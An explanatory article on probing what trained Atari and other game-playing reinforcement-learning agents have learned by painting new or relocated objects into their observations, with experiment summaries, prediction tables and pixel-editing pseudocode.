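# Testing trained game agents by inserting novel objects into what they see

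## What the test is for and what a game agent sees

A game agent is a trained program that receives observations from a video game and chooses actions. Most agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program plays for millions of frames and a training algorithm makes choices that tended to earn points more likely. Researchers then usually report the agent's score.

Two agents can reach the same score even if one responds to enemies wherever they appear and the other has learned what to do at each spot in its training scenes, regardless of what is there. To tell them apart, a tester can put a familiar object in a new place, or add an object the agent has never seen, and record the reaction. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from small networks, each trained on a single game, usually one for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s.

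### From the screen to a key press

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) set the pattern for agents that play from pixels. Its agent, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), plays inside an emulator, software that imitates the console. The emulator keeps the latent state, a record of where everything in the game is and how it is moving, but the agent never receives it. The agent gets a picture of the screen, which a preprocessing step has turned from colour to grey, shrunk and cropped from 210 by 160 pixels to 84 by 84.

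One such picture hides motion. A ball in the middle of the screen could be going either way. The usual remedy, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is to give the network the last four processed frames together, a frame stack, from which it can infer speed and direction. The stack is the agent's observation at that step. These conventions have lasted. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors and still trained their pixel agents on stacked grey frames of 84 by 84. (Their software can also supply a list of object positions and velocities in place of a picture. Other agents do without a stack, take one frame at a time and carry a memory forward.)

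The game then advances in a loop. The network takes the observation and outputs one number for each available action. The games that Mnih and colleagues used had between 4 and 18 actions. The agent uses these numbers to pick an action, the emulator updates the latent state and draws new screens, and the network receives the next observation. Agents commonly choose an action only once every four frames, and the emulator repeats that action in between. The policy is the rule, stored in the network's weights, that determines which action follows from an observation.

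In some agents the numbers are probabilities, and the agent draws its action from them. In DQN they are action values, which are predictions of future reward. The quantity they predict is the discounted return:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, normally the change in the game score, $T$ is the step at which the game ends, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a point 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a point now. At four frames a step and sixty frames a second, 100 steps is less than seven seconds of play, so the horizon is short. An action value is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, and DQN normally takes the action with the highest value. A value estimate predicts the return from the current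 observation without fixing the first action. Neither is in game points. Mnih and colleagues, for instance, changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training.

DQN's design allows the network to learn about either enemies or places on the screen. Its first two layers slide small filters across the picture, so a filter that responds to an enemy-shaped blob will do so more or less wherever the blob appears. The next layer has a separate weight for every position in the filtered picture. Training can set those weights to combine enemy signals from all over the screen, or to tie one action to one pattern in one corner.

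### What a score leaves open

The most extreme way to score without recognising anything is to replay a list of key presses. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and early versions of the Arcade Learning Environment, the research software that most of this work uses to run the games, added none. In almost every game, the same key presses from the same start therefore gave the same result.

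In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested an algorithm called the Brute. It stores every history of play, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. It has no representation of an alien or a shield, and uses each screen only to identify a point in a history. Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on each of five games. They then repeated the runs with "sticky actions", where the emulator has a 0.25 probability at each step of repeating the previous action instead of taking the agent's new one.

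| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but did very badly on Freeway. Adding a modest amount of randomness ruined the Brute's scores in all five games and barely changed DQN's, which is good evidence that DQN's actions depend on the screen.

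An agent can depend on the screen without recognising what is on it. It can link whole scenes to actions and do very well as long as those scenes recur. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) describes *Zelda* agents that trained on one level, came close to the maximum score there, and often did worse than random play on new levels. More variety in training does not always solve this. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents trained on 20,000 different mazes still did noticeably worse on new ones, though that task also required them to remember where they had been.

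Sticky actions do not solve this problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had trained with sticky actions for 200 million frames per game on altered versions of the same games, most of them easier. In one version of Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a motorway, the cars stand still. Human players improved on 13 of the 15 altered games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard pixel agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them.

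Pong illustrates one possible cause of such a loss. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Blüml and colleagues report earlier work in which agents had come to rely on the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was. When the experimenters hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents performed worse. Nobody could have noticed this reliance in the ordinary game, because the two heights closely match.

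### The hint-pixel experiment

Researchers had to discover the shortcut in the Pong case, but an older experiment included one on purpose. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, began with a strong "expert" agent for each of three games, Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, whose brightness encoded the expert's most likely action, and trained new agents to predict the expert's choice. They trained a control group the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels, so these agents had to predict the expert's choice from the ball, the paddles or the aliens.

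Training stopped after three million frames, when every agent was scoring at or above the human baseline. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, and neither could outsiders. They showed 31 students videos of one Breakout agent from each group and asked which had the more robust strategy. Fifteen picked the agent that was reading the hints and eleven picked the control.

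The experiment shows that an agent can score well by relying on a cue that has nothing to do with the game, and that neither its score nor its play reveals this. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The agents learned by imitating an expert, not from reward, and the cue was far more convenient than anything in a real game. Greydanus and colleagues called the example "contrived" in the workshop version of the paper.

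They used saliency maps to catch the hint readers. The method blurs one small patch of the frame at a time and measures how much the network's output shifts, and the patches that cause large shifts appear bright on the map. When shown the maps, 18 of the 31 students chose the control agent. But a saliency map shows only where the network is sensitive, so viewers have to infer why. According to Blüml and colleagues, saliency maps for Pong highlight the ball and both paddles, and anyone looking at them would conclude that the agent follows the ball. To find out what a network does with an object, researchers have to change the object. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a critique of how researchers use saliency maps, collected published claims based on them. One was Greydanus and colleagues' claim that their Pong agent had overfitted to its particular opponent, which the survey lists as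 lacking an experimental test.

### Learned features and memorised responses

A learned feature is an internal signal that responds to a kind of object across many positions and scenes. If a network has one for enemies, the signal rises when an enemy appears at the top left or the bottom right, alone or in a crowd, and the policy can use it in all those cases. A memorised response is an action or a value tied to particular scenes or positions from training. The Brute relies entirely on memorised responses, and a network that goes left whenever the screen looks like the third junction of level one comes close to doing the same.

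Most trained networks probably fall somewhere between these two extremes. One example is the rule "avoid anything bright on the left." It works in many scenes, so it is more than a memory of one scene, and it will save the agent from many enemies. But it will also make the agent run from a bright piece of fruit and ignore an enemy on the right. The Pong agent's use of the opponent's paddle also falls in between, since it works in any rally as long as the opponent keeps playing the same way.

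The hint readers fit less neatly because they had learned a general rule that would work in new scenes as long as the hints stayed accurate, but they didn't need a signal about the ball. An agent can therefore learn more than memorised scenes without tracking the right object, so a tester who has ruled out memory still has to find out which property of the screen the agent is using. Whether a signal that tracks enemies amounts to understanding them is a separate question.

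### An enemy in an empty corridor

For example, an agent might be trained on a maze game in which no enemy ever enters one corridor. At the junction where the corridor begins, the agent always turns left into it and eats the pellets there. The tester then adds an enemy to the corridor, either by painting it into the picture or by adding it to the latent state, and changes nothing else.

Suppose the agent has learned a feature for enemies, and its policy uses that feature to avoid them. The feature activates even though the enemy is in a new place, the action value of going left drops, and the agent waits or turns away. If the agent has instead memorised a response to the junction, it goes left into the enemy, because the scene is still nearly the one it trained on. Both explanations fit the agent's actions in every training scene, so the test uses a scene where they lead to different actions.

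The corridor must have been empty throughout training. If enemies had sometimes appeared there, the agent could have learned a separate response to that scene, and turning away would not show that it generalises. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an agent that keeps a table with one entry for each situation. With enough exploration, the table could hold the right entry for every situation reachable in play, yet few people would say that the agent generalises. The paper therefore tests agents in valid game states that no sequence of actions could have produced.

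A single result from the corridor can still be misleading. An agent that avoids anything bright on the left will also turn away, so the tester needs a second object, such as a bonus of the same brightness, to detect this. An agent that walks on may have little reward to lose. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that Ms. Pac-Man gives a reward of zero when a ghost catches the player, so the player loses only the points it would have collected afterwards.

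The agent may also perform badly simply because the scene has changed. Witty and colleagues trained an agent on their own version of Amidar, a maze game in which the player earns points by travelling each stretch of track for the first time. They then started it from its usual position with one stretch already filled in. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level and gave it nothing new to avoid, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. If such a harmless edit can do that, a drop in score after someone adds an enemy is weak evidence that the agent recognised the enemy. The tester has to look for the specific action expected from an agent that recognises the enemy, which in the corridor is turning away from it.

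## Choosing the object and writing down what each explanation predicts

The corridor test puts a known enemy in one new place. The tester could instead have added a second pellet, an enemy in a different shade or a shape from another game, each of which would test something different. The easiest way to choose is to list the explanations for how the agent plays, work out which action each one predicts for a given object in a given place, and keep the objects for which the predictions differ. If every explanation predicts the same action, the test can't distinguish between them, however odd the object looks.

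### A familiar object in a new place

Moving a familiar object tests whether an agent is responding to the object or to the place where it usually is. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. The agent trained on 100,000 software-generated levels, too many for it to get by on a few memorised routes, but in every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

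Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random, reachable spots. The agent generally went past it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the enemies and obstacles, so moving the coin had not impaired its ability to play. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays competent in the new scene but heads for something other than what earned reward in training.

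An agent that always runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than that baseline implies, so saying that it ignored the coin is slightly too strong.

Whether a place is new to the agent depends on its training levels. When just 2% of those levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the moved coin far more often. Variety in training does not always help this much. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained on randomly varied grid worlds still pursued the wrong goal. Methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, did better.

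The moved coin also leaves two explanations standing. An agent that always goes right and an agent that heads for the wall at the end would both run past it. Langosco and colleagues separated these with another edit, an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits "go right" and not "go to the wall". (Its value estimate was highest just before the wall, so the explanation that fits an agent's actions may not fit its value estimates.)

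### How the wrong location hides a difference

A well-chosen object can still fail as a test if it is put in the wrong place. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained two agents to collect a reward in a square room. During training, the reward could appear anywhere in the room for agent A, but only in the southern quadrant for agent B. They then moved the reward around and used 1,000 runs per agent to estimate how often each one collected it.

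| Location of the reward | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| South | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| West | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| East | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| North | 0.985 | 0.230 |

A tester who only used the southern quadrant would conclude that both agents can find a reward wherever it is. Bayes' rule puts a number on how little that test is worth. Suppose the tester has one of the two agents and does not know which. After a result $r$, the odds are:

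$$\frac{P(A \mid r)}{P(B \mid r)} = \frac{P(r \mid A)}{P(r \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If the odds start even and the agent collects a reward in the south, they move to 0.988/0.986, or about 1.002 to 1, so the tester learns almost nothing. In the north, one success moves the odds to 4.3 to 1 in favour of agent A, and one failure moves them to about 51 to 1 in favour of agent B.

In practice, a tester will rarely have these probabilities. Déletang and colleagues get theirs by running agents whose training is known, which is practical for small games but takes a lot of compute for large ones. Even a rough guess, though, would rule out the southern quadrant here.

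Agent B also shows why testing one location is seldom enough. It collected the reward in the west in 71% of runs, so it had learned more than a fixed route to the south, but it failed in most runs in the north. A tester who tried only the west would think the problem was mild.

### Familiar objects in unusual numbers

An agent can also rely on the usual number of each object. Langosco and colleagues tested this in a maze with keys and chests, where the agent earns reward only for opening chests and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

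Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. This behaviour is hard to explain as a memorised response to a scene. It looks more like the agent had learned a feature for keys and a poor rule about what to do with them.

The closest experiment to the corridor test adds a single pellet. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) built a version of DQN that, for each action, stores 20 learned patterns, each tied to a fixed value. The network estimates an action's value from how well the current observation matches those patterns, and a decoder can turn the patterns into pictures. For Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures contained yellow blobs in many parts of the maze. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that the agent had memorised positions of Pac-Man and an action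 for each.

The researchers placed an extra pellet right beside a route that the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and continued along its route. The network's matches to its stored patterns were also very confident at the start, which the researchers took as a sign that the network had probably not registered the pellet at all.

Their Space Invaders test rearranged familiar objects. The agent habitually shot from the far left, which worked well against the triangular group of ships used in training. When the triangle was inverted, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships.

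Both results are what you would expect if the agent had memorised its responses, but they come from two hand-picked scenes. The supplement adds a few more for Ms. Pac-Man, including one with a more standard agent, but gives no success rate over a larger set. Annasamy and Sycara designed the scenes after watching the agent play and looking at the decoded pictures, so they were looking for failures. Scenes chosen this way can reveal a weakness, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

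Annasamy and Sycara's own measure of agreement gives the memorisation account only modest support. They compared each screen directly with the decoded pictures, used the closest matches to pick an action, and checked how often the agent chose the same one. The best agreement was about 31%, against about 11% for random choice among nine actions. With the grey, shrunken frames it was at most 20%. They write that 80 to 90% would have suggested memorised configurations, and that poor decoding may explain the gap. If so, the decoded pictures are also weak evidence of memorisation.

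How they made the scenes also matters. The supplement explains, in its discussion of Ms. Pac-Man, that their software gave no access to the game's internal state, so a person had to play the game into the required position. The "extra" pellet was so presumably an ordinary one that the player had left uneaten, and the ghosts may have been in different places too. The paper doesn't separately explain how they inverted the Space Invaders formation.

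Another image in the supplement shows Pac-Man in several places at once. Annasamy and Sycara made it by overlaying training frames and keeping the brightest value at each pixel. The network strongly favoured all four actions they examined, as if each Pac-Man triggered its own response. They concede that the scene is probably meaningless as a game state, but the result suggests that the network handled regions of the maze separately.

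### Splitting cues that always went together

In most games an object's colour, shape and usual surroundings appear together, so an agent can learn to rely on any one of them. A tester can find out which by building a scene in which each would lead the agent to act differently.

In a clear example, Déletang and colleagues trained two agents to walk up a T-shaped maze and turn left or right to find a reward. Agent A trained only in mazes where the reward was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and reward side. In mazes that kept agent A's pairing, both agents found the reward nearly every time. When the researchers moved the reward without changing the floor, agent A went to the correct side only about half the time, while agent B still did so in over 99% of runs. When they set the floor at random, agent A's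 turns followed the floor and agent B's did not.

In a game with richer pictures, the tester may not know all the cues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then replaced the line with two new objects, a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, a count that excludes trials where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agent seemed to have learned the colour of its goal rather than the shape.

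Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They first noticed a problem with the original maze. The software draws it at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, and the shrinking wiped out the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. In many trials, then, the agent had no choice to make. (An Atari tester faces the same risk, and should look at the final observation and not just the game screen.)

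Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends, and lines and gems in pure colours that stayed visible. They trained 100 agents identically except for the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent then played the same 1,000 test levels. An agent heading for one object accidentally steps on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated an 80% rate as a full preference.

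Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green, many agents went for the line, although its shape hadn't changed. This is probably because the network receives the picture as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line appears in both the red and green grids. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green grid will also find a green line there, but not a red one. An agent that relies on the red grid will do the reverse.

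To check, they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in this test accounted for a little over half of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line ($R^2$ = 0.56), so the colour grid explains much of the behaviour but not all. They could not explain why, in a further batch trained on a red line, about half the agents went for a yellow line and half for a red gem.

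A tester who had written down only "colour" and "shape" would have counted the green line as evidence for shape, when the correct explanation was neither. Testing only one agent would also have been misleading, because the training seed alone could change which object an agent went for. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one both played competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

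### A sprite the agent has never seen

An unknown sprite has no correct response until someone assigns it a role. Suppose the tester puts a purple star in the corridor. Training attached no reward or penalty to purple stars, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid or approach this one. If the star is only drawn onto the image the agent sees, walking through it is harmless. If the tester also makes it deadly, an agent that meets it for the first time can't know that. The agent can respond correctly only by luck, because the star resembles something familiar, or after learning from experience.

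The role of a familiar object can also change with the agent's reward. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three Pac-Man agents. One received the normal game reward, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one earned a point for every step it survived the ghosts. An extra power pill beside the route ought to attract the second agent strongly, but it gives the third no direct reward. The tester therefore has to check what an agent was rewarded for before calling its response wrong.

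An unknown sprite can reveal which of an agent's existing responses it applies to a new shape. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, trained to reach a red line, picked it over a blue or green line more than 80% of the time. Even an agent that headed straight for the red line and ignored the other would be expected to score lower, so these agents seemed to be steering around the new lines. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have treated them as walls. Another agent with the same training competently pursued blue lines when the alternative was green. Training had given blue and green no meaning, so it's hard to call either response a mistake.

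A sprite that shares one property with a known object, such as an enemy's brightness, is usually more informative than a completely unfamiliar one, because the explanations make predictions about it.

### Letting a generative model propose the scene

Testers tend to insert objects they already think are important. They can find others by using a generative model, a network trained to produce new pictures like the ones in its training data.

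Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained such a model on 10,000 frames of an agent's play. The model compresses a frame into 100 numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. The researchers then searched for numbers that produce a picture with a chosen effect on the agent, such as a very high value for one action or a low value for even the best action.

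They tried this on Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. For each action, they searched for pictures in which the agent gave that action a high value. Many showed a nearly empty oxygen gauge, even for actions other than going up, which suggested that the agent hadn't learned to surface. When they ran the agent in the normal game, it mostly died of suffocation.

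In a driving simulator, they trained a car among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully. The scenes they generated for low expected reward included other cars and traffic lights but no one about to be hit. They then let the car drive among pedestrians who walked into the road looking at their phones, and it ran into them. In both cases, they suspected a flaw from the generated pictures and confirmed it with runs in the simulator or game.

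Huber and colleagues start from a real frame and look for a small change that would make the agent act differently. They sort recorded frames by the action the agent chose, then train a network to turn a frame from one group into one from another while changing as little as possible. In their example, Pac-Man goes left although the quickest way to a pill is to the right. When the network removes a ghost from the frame, the agent goes right. A tester can turn this into an insertion test by finding new scenes without a ghost, adding one at the same distance, and checking whether the agent turns away.

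Generated pictures are less useful as the test itself. The models that generate them learn from frames of the agent's own play, so they will mostly rearrange things the agent has already seen. They also make errors, and an agent that reacts to a generated picture may be reacting to one of those errors. When Rupprecht and colleagues let an agent play from reconstructed frames, its Pong score stayed at 14, but its Q*bert score fell from 64 to 31.

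### A prediction table for the corridor

In the maze game, suppose that the agent sees greyscale images, that enemies always have the same bright shade, and that neither enemies nor fruit ever appeared in the left corridor during training. At the junction, the agent nearly always goes left. The right corridor also has pellets, so the agent loses little by turning away from the left one.

The tester inserts one object at a time, always at the same spot in the left corridor, and records the agent's first turn. "Away" means the agent waits or goes right.

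| Explanation | Normal enemy | Enemy darkened to the shade of a pellet | Fruit as bright as an enemy | Unknown sprite as bright as an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the enemy's shape in any shade | Away | Away | Left | No firm prediction |
| Avoids the enemy's shape only in its usual shade | Away | Left | Left | No firm prediction |
| Avoids anything bright on the left | Away | Left | Away | Away |
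| Has memorised a left turn at this junction | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Plays badly whenever the picture is unfamiliar | Erratic | Erratic | Erratic | Erratic |

A tester can't distinguish the first three explanations using the normal enemy alone. Adding the darkened enemy and the fruit gives every row its own pattern of predictions. The unknown sprite isn't needed to tell the explanations apart, so a tester who is short of time should drop it.

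The tester needs to define "away", "left" and "erratic" numerically before the first run. For instance, the tester might start the agent 100 times with the other enemies in different places, and record "left" if it goes left at least 80 times, "away" if it does so at most 20 times, and "erratic" for anything in between. These cut-offs are arbitrary, and the tester should first check how often the agent goes left with nothing inserted. A weak aversion to enemies could also produce a result in the middle range, but then the fruit should still produce a clear "left". The tester can add an expected ordering of value estimates to each cell in the same way, and will need control sprites to rule out a reaction to the editing itself.

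It also helps to decide in advance which runs to exclude, such as the trials in which the gem lay behind the red line, and how many separately trained agents to test. Each agent's results should be reported separately, because averaging over agents that use different cues could make their play look erratic.

Some results will not match any row in the table. For example, an agent might go left past the normal enemy and turn away from the darkened one. The tester should then record that none of the explanations fits, look for another, and test it on new scenes. Writing the table beforehand makes it much harder to reinterpret "avoids the enemy's shape" to fit whatever the agent did.

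## Inserting an object by editing the pixels

The simplest way to add an object is to paint it into the picture on its way from the emulator to the agent. This pixel-level edit changes what the agent receives but not the game's latent state. The tester needs to know how to capture the screen, but not how the game stores its enemies. The drawback is that the object can't hurt the player or be destroyed, because it exists only in the picture.

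*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in Seaquest, a submarine game in which fish are enemies. The fish arrive in such a regular pattern that an agent could do well by learning the schedule. The researchers pasted in an extra fish that came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent moved towards the fish, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the pixels, so the shot couldn't destroy it, and the agent then turned back and fired again.

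That second shot is hard to explain as part of a memorised routine. Mott and colleagues conclude that their agent can generalise to configurations it has never seen, but they show only one sequence with one kind of object. An agent that fires at anything coming in from the side would have done the same. Testing a harmless object on the same path would have helped to rule out this explanation.

### Pasting the sprite into every frame

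The tester starts with two small pictures of the same size. One is the sprite in colour. The other is a mask, which holds a 1 wherever the sprite is solid and a 0 wherever the background should show through. For an Atari game, both can come from a recorded screen, because the sprites have hard edges and few colours. At each pixel, with $m$ as the mask's value there, the edit is:

$$\text{new frame} = (1 - m)\cdot\text{frame} + m\cdot\text{sprite}$$

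Without the mask, the sprite would bring a rectangle of its old background with it, and the agent might react to the rectangle.

Editing one frame is rarely enough, because a standard agent infers motion from its stack of four frames. An enemy seems to have appeared suddenly if it is only in the newest frame, and seems to be standing still if it is at the same spot in all four, which enemies in many games never do. So the tester has to give the sprite a path and paste it at the right point on that path in each frame. If the agent acts once every four screens and the enemy moves one pixel per screen, the sprite should shift by four pixels between stacked frames and by twelve from the oldest to the newest. The path also has to be possible for a real enemy, so in the corridor it can't start inside a wall.

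In practice, the tester has to edit eight screens, because each of the four stacked frames combines two. Atari games often draw an object on only some of the screens, which makes it flicker, so the usual preprocessing takes the last two screens before each decision and keeps the brighter value at every pixel. If the tester misses one screen of a pair, this step keeps a bright sprite on a dark background but erases a dark sprite on a bright one.

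The pseudocode below builds one observation with the sprite and one without, from the same saved screens.

```
sprite, mask = cut_out(enemy)             # h x w pixels; mask is 1 on the sprite, 0 around it
plain, edited = [], []                    # the two stacks for the network

for k in [3, 2, 1, 0]:                    # oldest stacked frame first
    a, b = [], []
    for t in [now - 4*k - 1, now - 4*k]:  # the two screens that make up one frame
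        screen = saved_screens[t]         # 210 x 160, in colour
        x, y = path(t)                    # where the enemy would be at time t
        new = copy(screen)
        patch = new[y:y+h, x:x+w]
        new[y:y+h, x:x+w] = (1 - mask) * patch + mask * sprite
        a.append(screen)
        b.append(new)
    plain.append(preprocess(a))           # merge the pair, turn grey, shrink to 84 x 84
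    edited.append(preprocess(b))

print(network(plain), network(edited))
```

This shows the network's reaction at one moment. To see what the agent does next, the tester pastes the sprite into each new screen while the game runs, as Mott and colleagues did. Their agent carries a memory from frame to frame instead of receiving a stack of frames. For such an agent, the tester has to paste in the sprite from the moment it would come into view, and start the edited and unedited runs from the same saved memory.

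As a shortcut, Huber and colleagues edit a single colour frame, stack four copies of it and then apply the preprocessing. Their network, which can remove a ghost from a Pac-Man frame, then only has to produce one picture, but the observation no longer contains any motion. A tester who does the same should compare the result with four copies of the unedited frame, not with the original stack, because otherwise the measured effect will include the effect of freezing the screen.

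### An edit that never reaches the agent

Game software builds an observation in layers called wrappers, each of which changes what the layer below returns. A new wrapper between the emulator and the preprocessing can insert the object if the preprocessing uses the frames that the new wrapper returns. This works with Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, part of a library of training algorithms. Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*, part of a standard library for running games, discards those frames and reads the screen directly from the emulator, so the agent never receives the inserted object.

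This bug is easy to mistake for a finding. The agent turns left at the junction as usual, which matches the "memorised left turn" row of the prediction table. The tester can catch the bug by saving the final observation with and without the edit and subtracting one from the other. If the difference is zero everywhere, the sprite never reached the agent's input.

The two libraries also differ in how they merge a pair of screens. Gymnasium, the Farama library, turns each screen grey and then keeps the brighter value for each pixel. Stable-Baselines3 first keeps the higher value for each of red, green and blue, then turns the result grey. A pixel that is red on one screen and green on the next therefore becomes yellow, which converts to a brighter grey than either colour would. The tester should therefore use the same preprocessing code that the agent trained with.

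### What is left of the sprite

Reducing the screen from 210 by 160 pixels to 84 by 84 makes each new pixel cover 2.5 rows and about 1.9 columns of the original. A sprite 8 pixels wide and 10 tall shrinks from 80 pixels to about 17, or roughly 4 by 4.

Sprites lose most of their shape at that size. In the corridor test, the enemy and an equally bright piece of fruit might both shrink to nearly the same blob. An agent that avoids the enemy's shape in its usual shade would then avoid the fruit as well, and the tester could no longer tell it from an agent that avoids anything bright on the left. Testers can catch this problem by shrinking the candidate sprites and looking at them before filling in the prediction table.

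Colour is lost too. The usual conversion to grey adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pure red of 255 and a pure green of 130 both become a grey of 76. A green enemy and a red one can therefore look the same to the agent. Such pairs are common on the Atari because colours at the same brightness level should come out as similar greys. The console makes its 128 colours by combining 16 hues with eight levels of brightness, according to CPCWiki, a hobbyist site about old computers. When the prediction table specifies fruit "as bright as an enemy", the tester should calculate the greys and not judge by eye.

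The edit should therefore normally come before the reduction. Suppose a white sprite 10 rows tall sits on a black background. If its top edge lines up with the grid of the small picture, it fills exactly four rows. If it is one row lower, it fills three rows completely, and the rows above and below become greys of about 60% and 40% of full brightness. Real enemies go through this blurring, so a crisp white block pasted straight into the small picture may look unlike anything in the agent's training. If the tester only has the small pictures, the next best option is to shrink the mask along with the sprite, so that $m$ takes values between 0 and 1 at the edges. This gives the right greys as long as the background under the sprite is uniform.

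The shrinking method also matters. Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3 average over the area that each small pixel covers. A public version of the Rainbow algorithm on GitHub instead interpolates between neighbouring pixels, and at this reduction one screen row in five has no effect on the result. An object one pixel tall could disappear on some rows and show up clearly on others. A tester who tries several slightly different positions is less likely to be misled.

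### Surrounded by fish, crabs and aliens

The most thorough published test of this kind is Davidson and Lake's *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They used Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo before freezing to death. The player loses a life to crabs and other dangerous animals, and earns bonus points for fish.

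Their agents used Rainbow, a descendant of DQN that combines several later improvements, in the same public version that drops one row in five. Davidson and Lake tested whether giving an agent the objects ready-made would help. They wrote software that used colour and screen position to sort the pixels of each full-size colour frame into eight kinds of object, such as fish, bear or igloo. For each kind, it produced a mask, a black-and-white picture marking where those objects were. They trained ten agents in each of four conditions, for ten million steps per agent, or about 185 hours of play at human speed.

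| Condition | What the agent receives | Mean score after seven days' worth of play |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Four grey frames | 9,748 |
| Pixels+Objects | The frames and eight masks for each | 14,277 |
| Objects | The masks alone | 14,698 |
| Grouped | The frames, with all moving objects in a single mask | 13,169 |

The standard errors range from about 1,200 to 2,000 points, so the gap between Pixels and the two conditions with full masks is fairly clear, but the order of the other three conditions is unclear.

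For the insertion test, Davidson and Lake took a frame from the game and surrounded the player with more animals than ever appear at once in normal play. They made one version with fish, one with crabs, and two with aliens from Space Invaders, which no agent had ever encountered. The aliens went in the mask for edible animals in one alien version and in the mask for dangerous animals in the other. They changed the pixels and masks together and recorded each agent's value estimate (its highest action value) before and after the edit.

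The Pixels agents lowered their value estimates in all four scenes, including the one full of fish. The Pixels+Objects and Objects agents followed the labels, raising their estimates among fish and "good" aliens and lowering them among crabs and "bad" aliens. Both groups differed significantly from the Pixels agents in the fish and good-alien scenes (P < 0.001). Within each of the two groups, every pair of scenes differed significantly except the pairs with the same label, so these agents valued a good alien about as much as a fish.

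In a second, harder scene, Davidson and Lake put the player on a lone ice floe surrounded by crabs, with nowhere to go, and then added more floes. In two versions the new floes led nowhere and the player was certain to die. In a third they formed an escape route to land, where the player could finish the level at once for a large bonus. A good player would value the third version far more than the other two, but nearly all the differences in the agents' value estimates were small. The only statistically significant difference was between the escape route and one of the fatal versions, for the Pixels+Objects agents. With four groups of agents and two such comparisons in each, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

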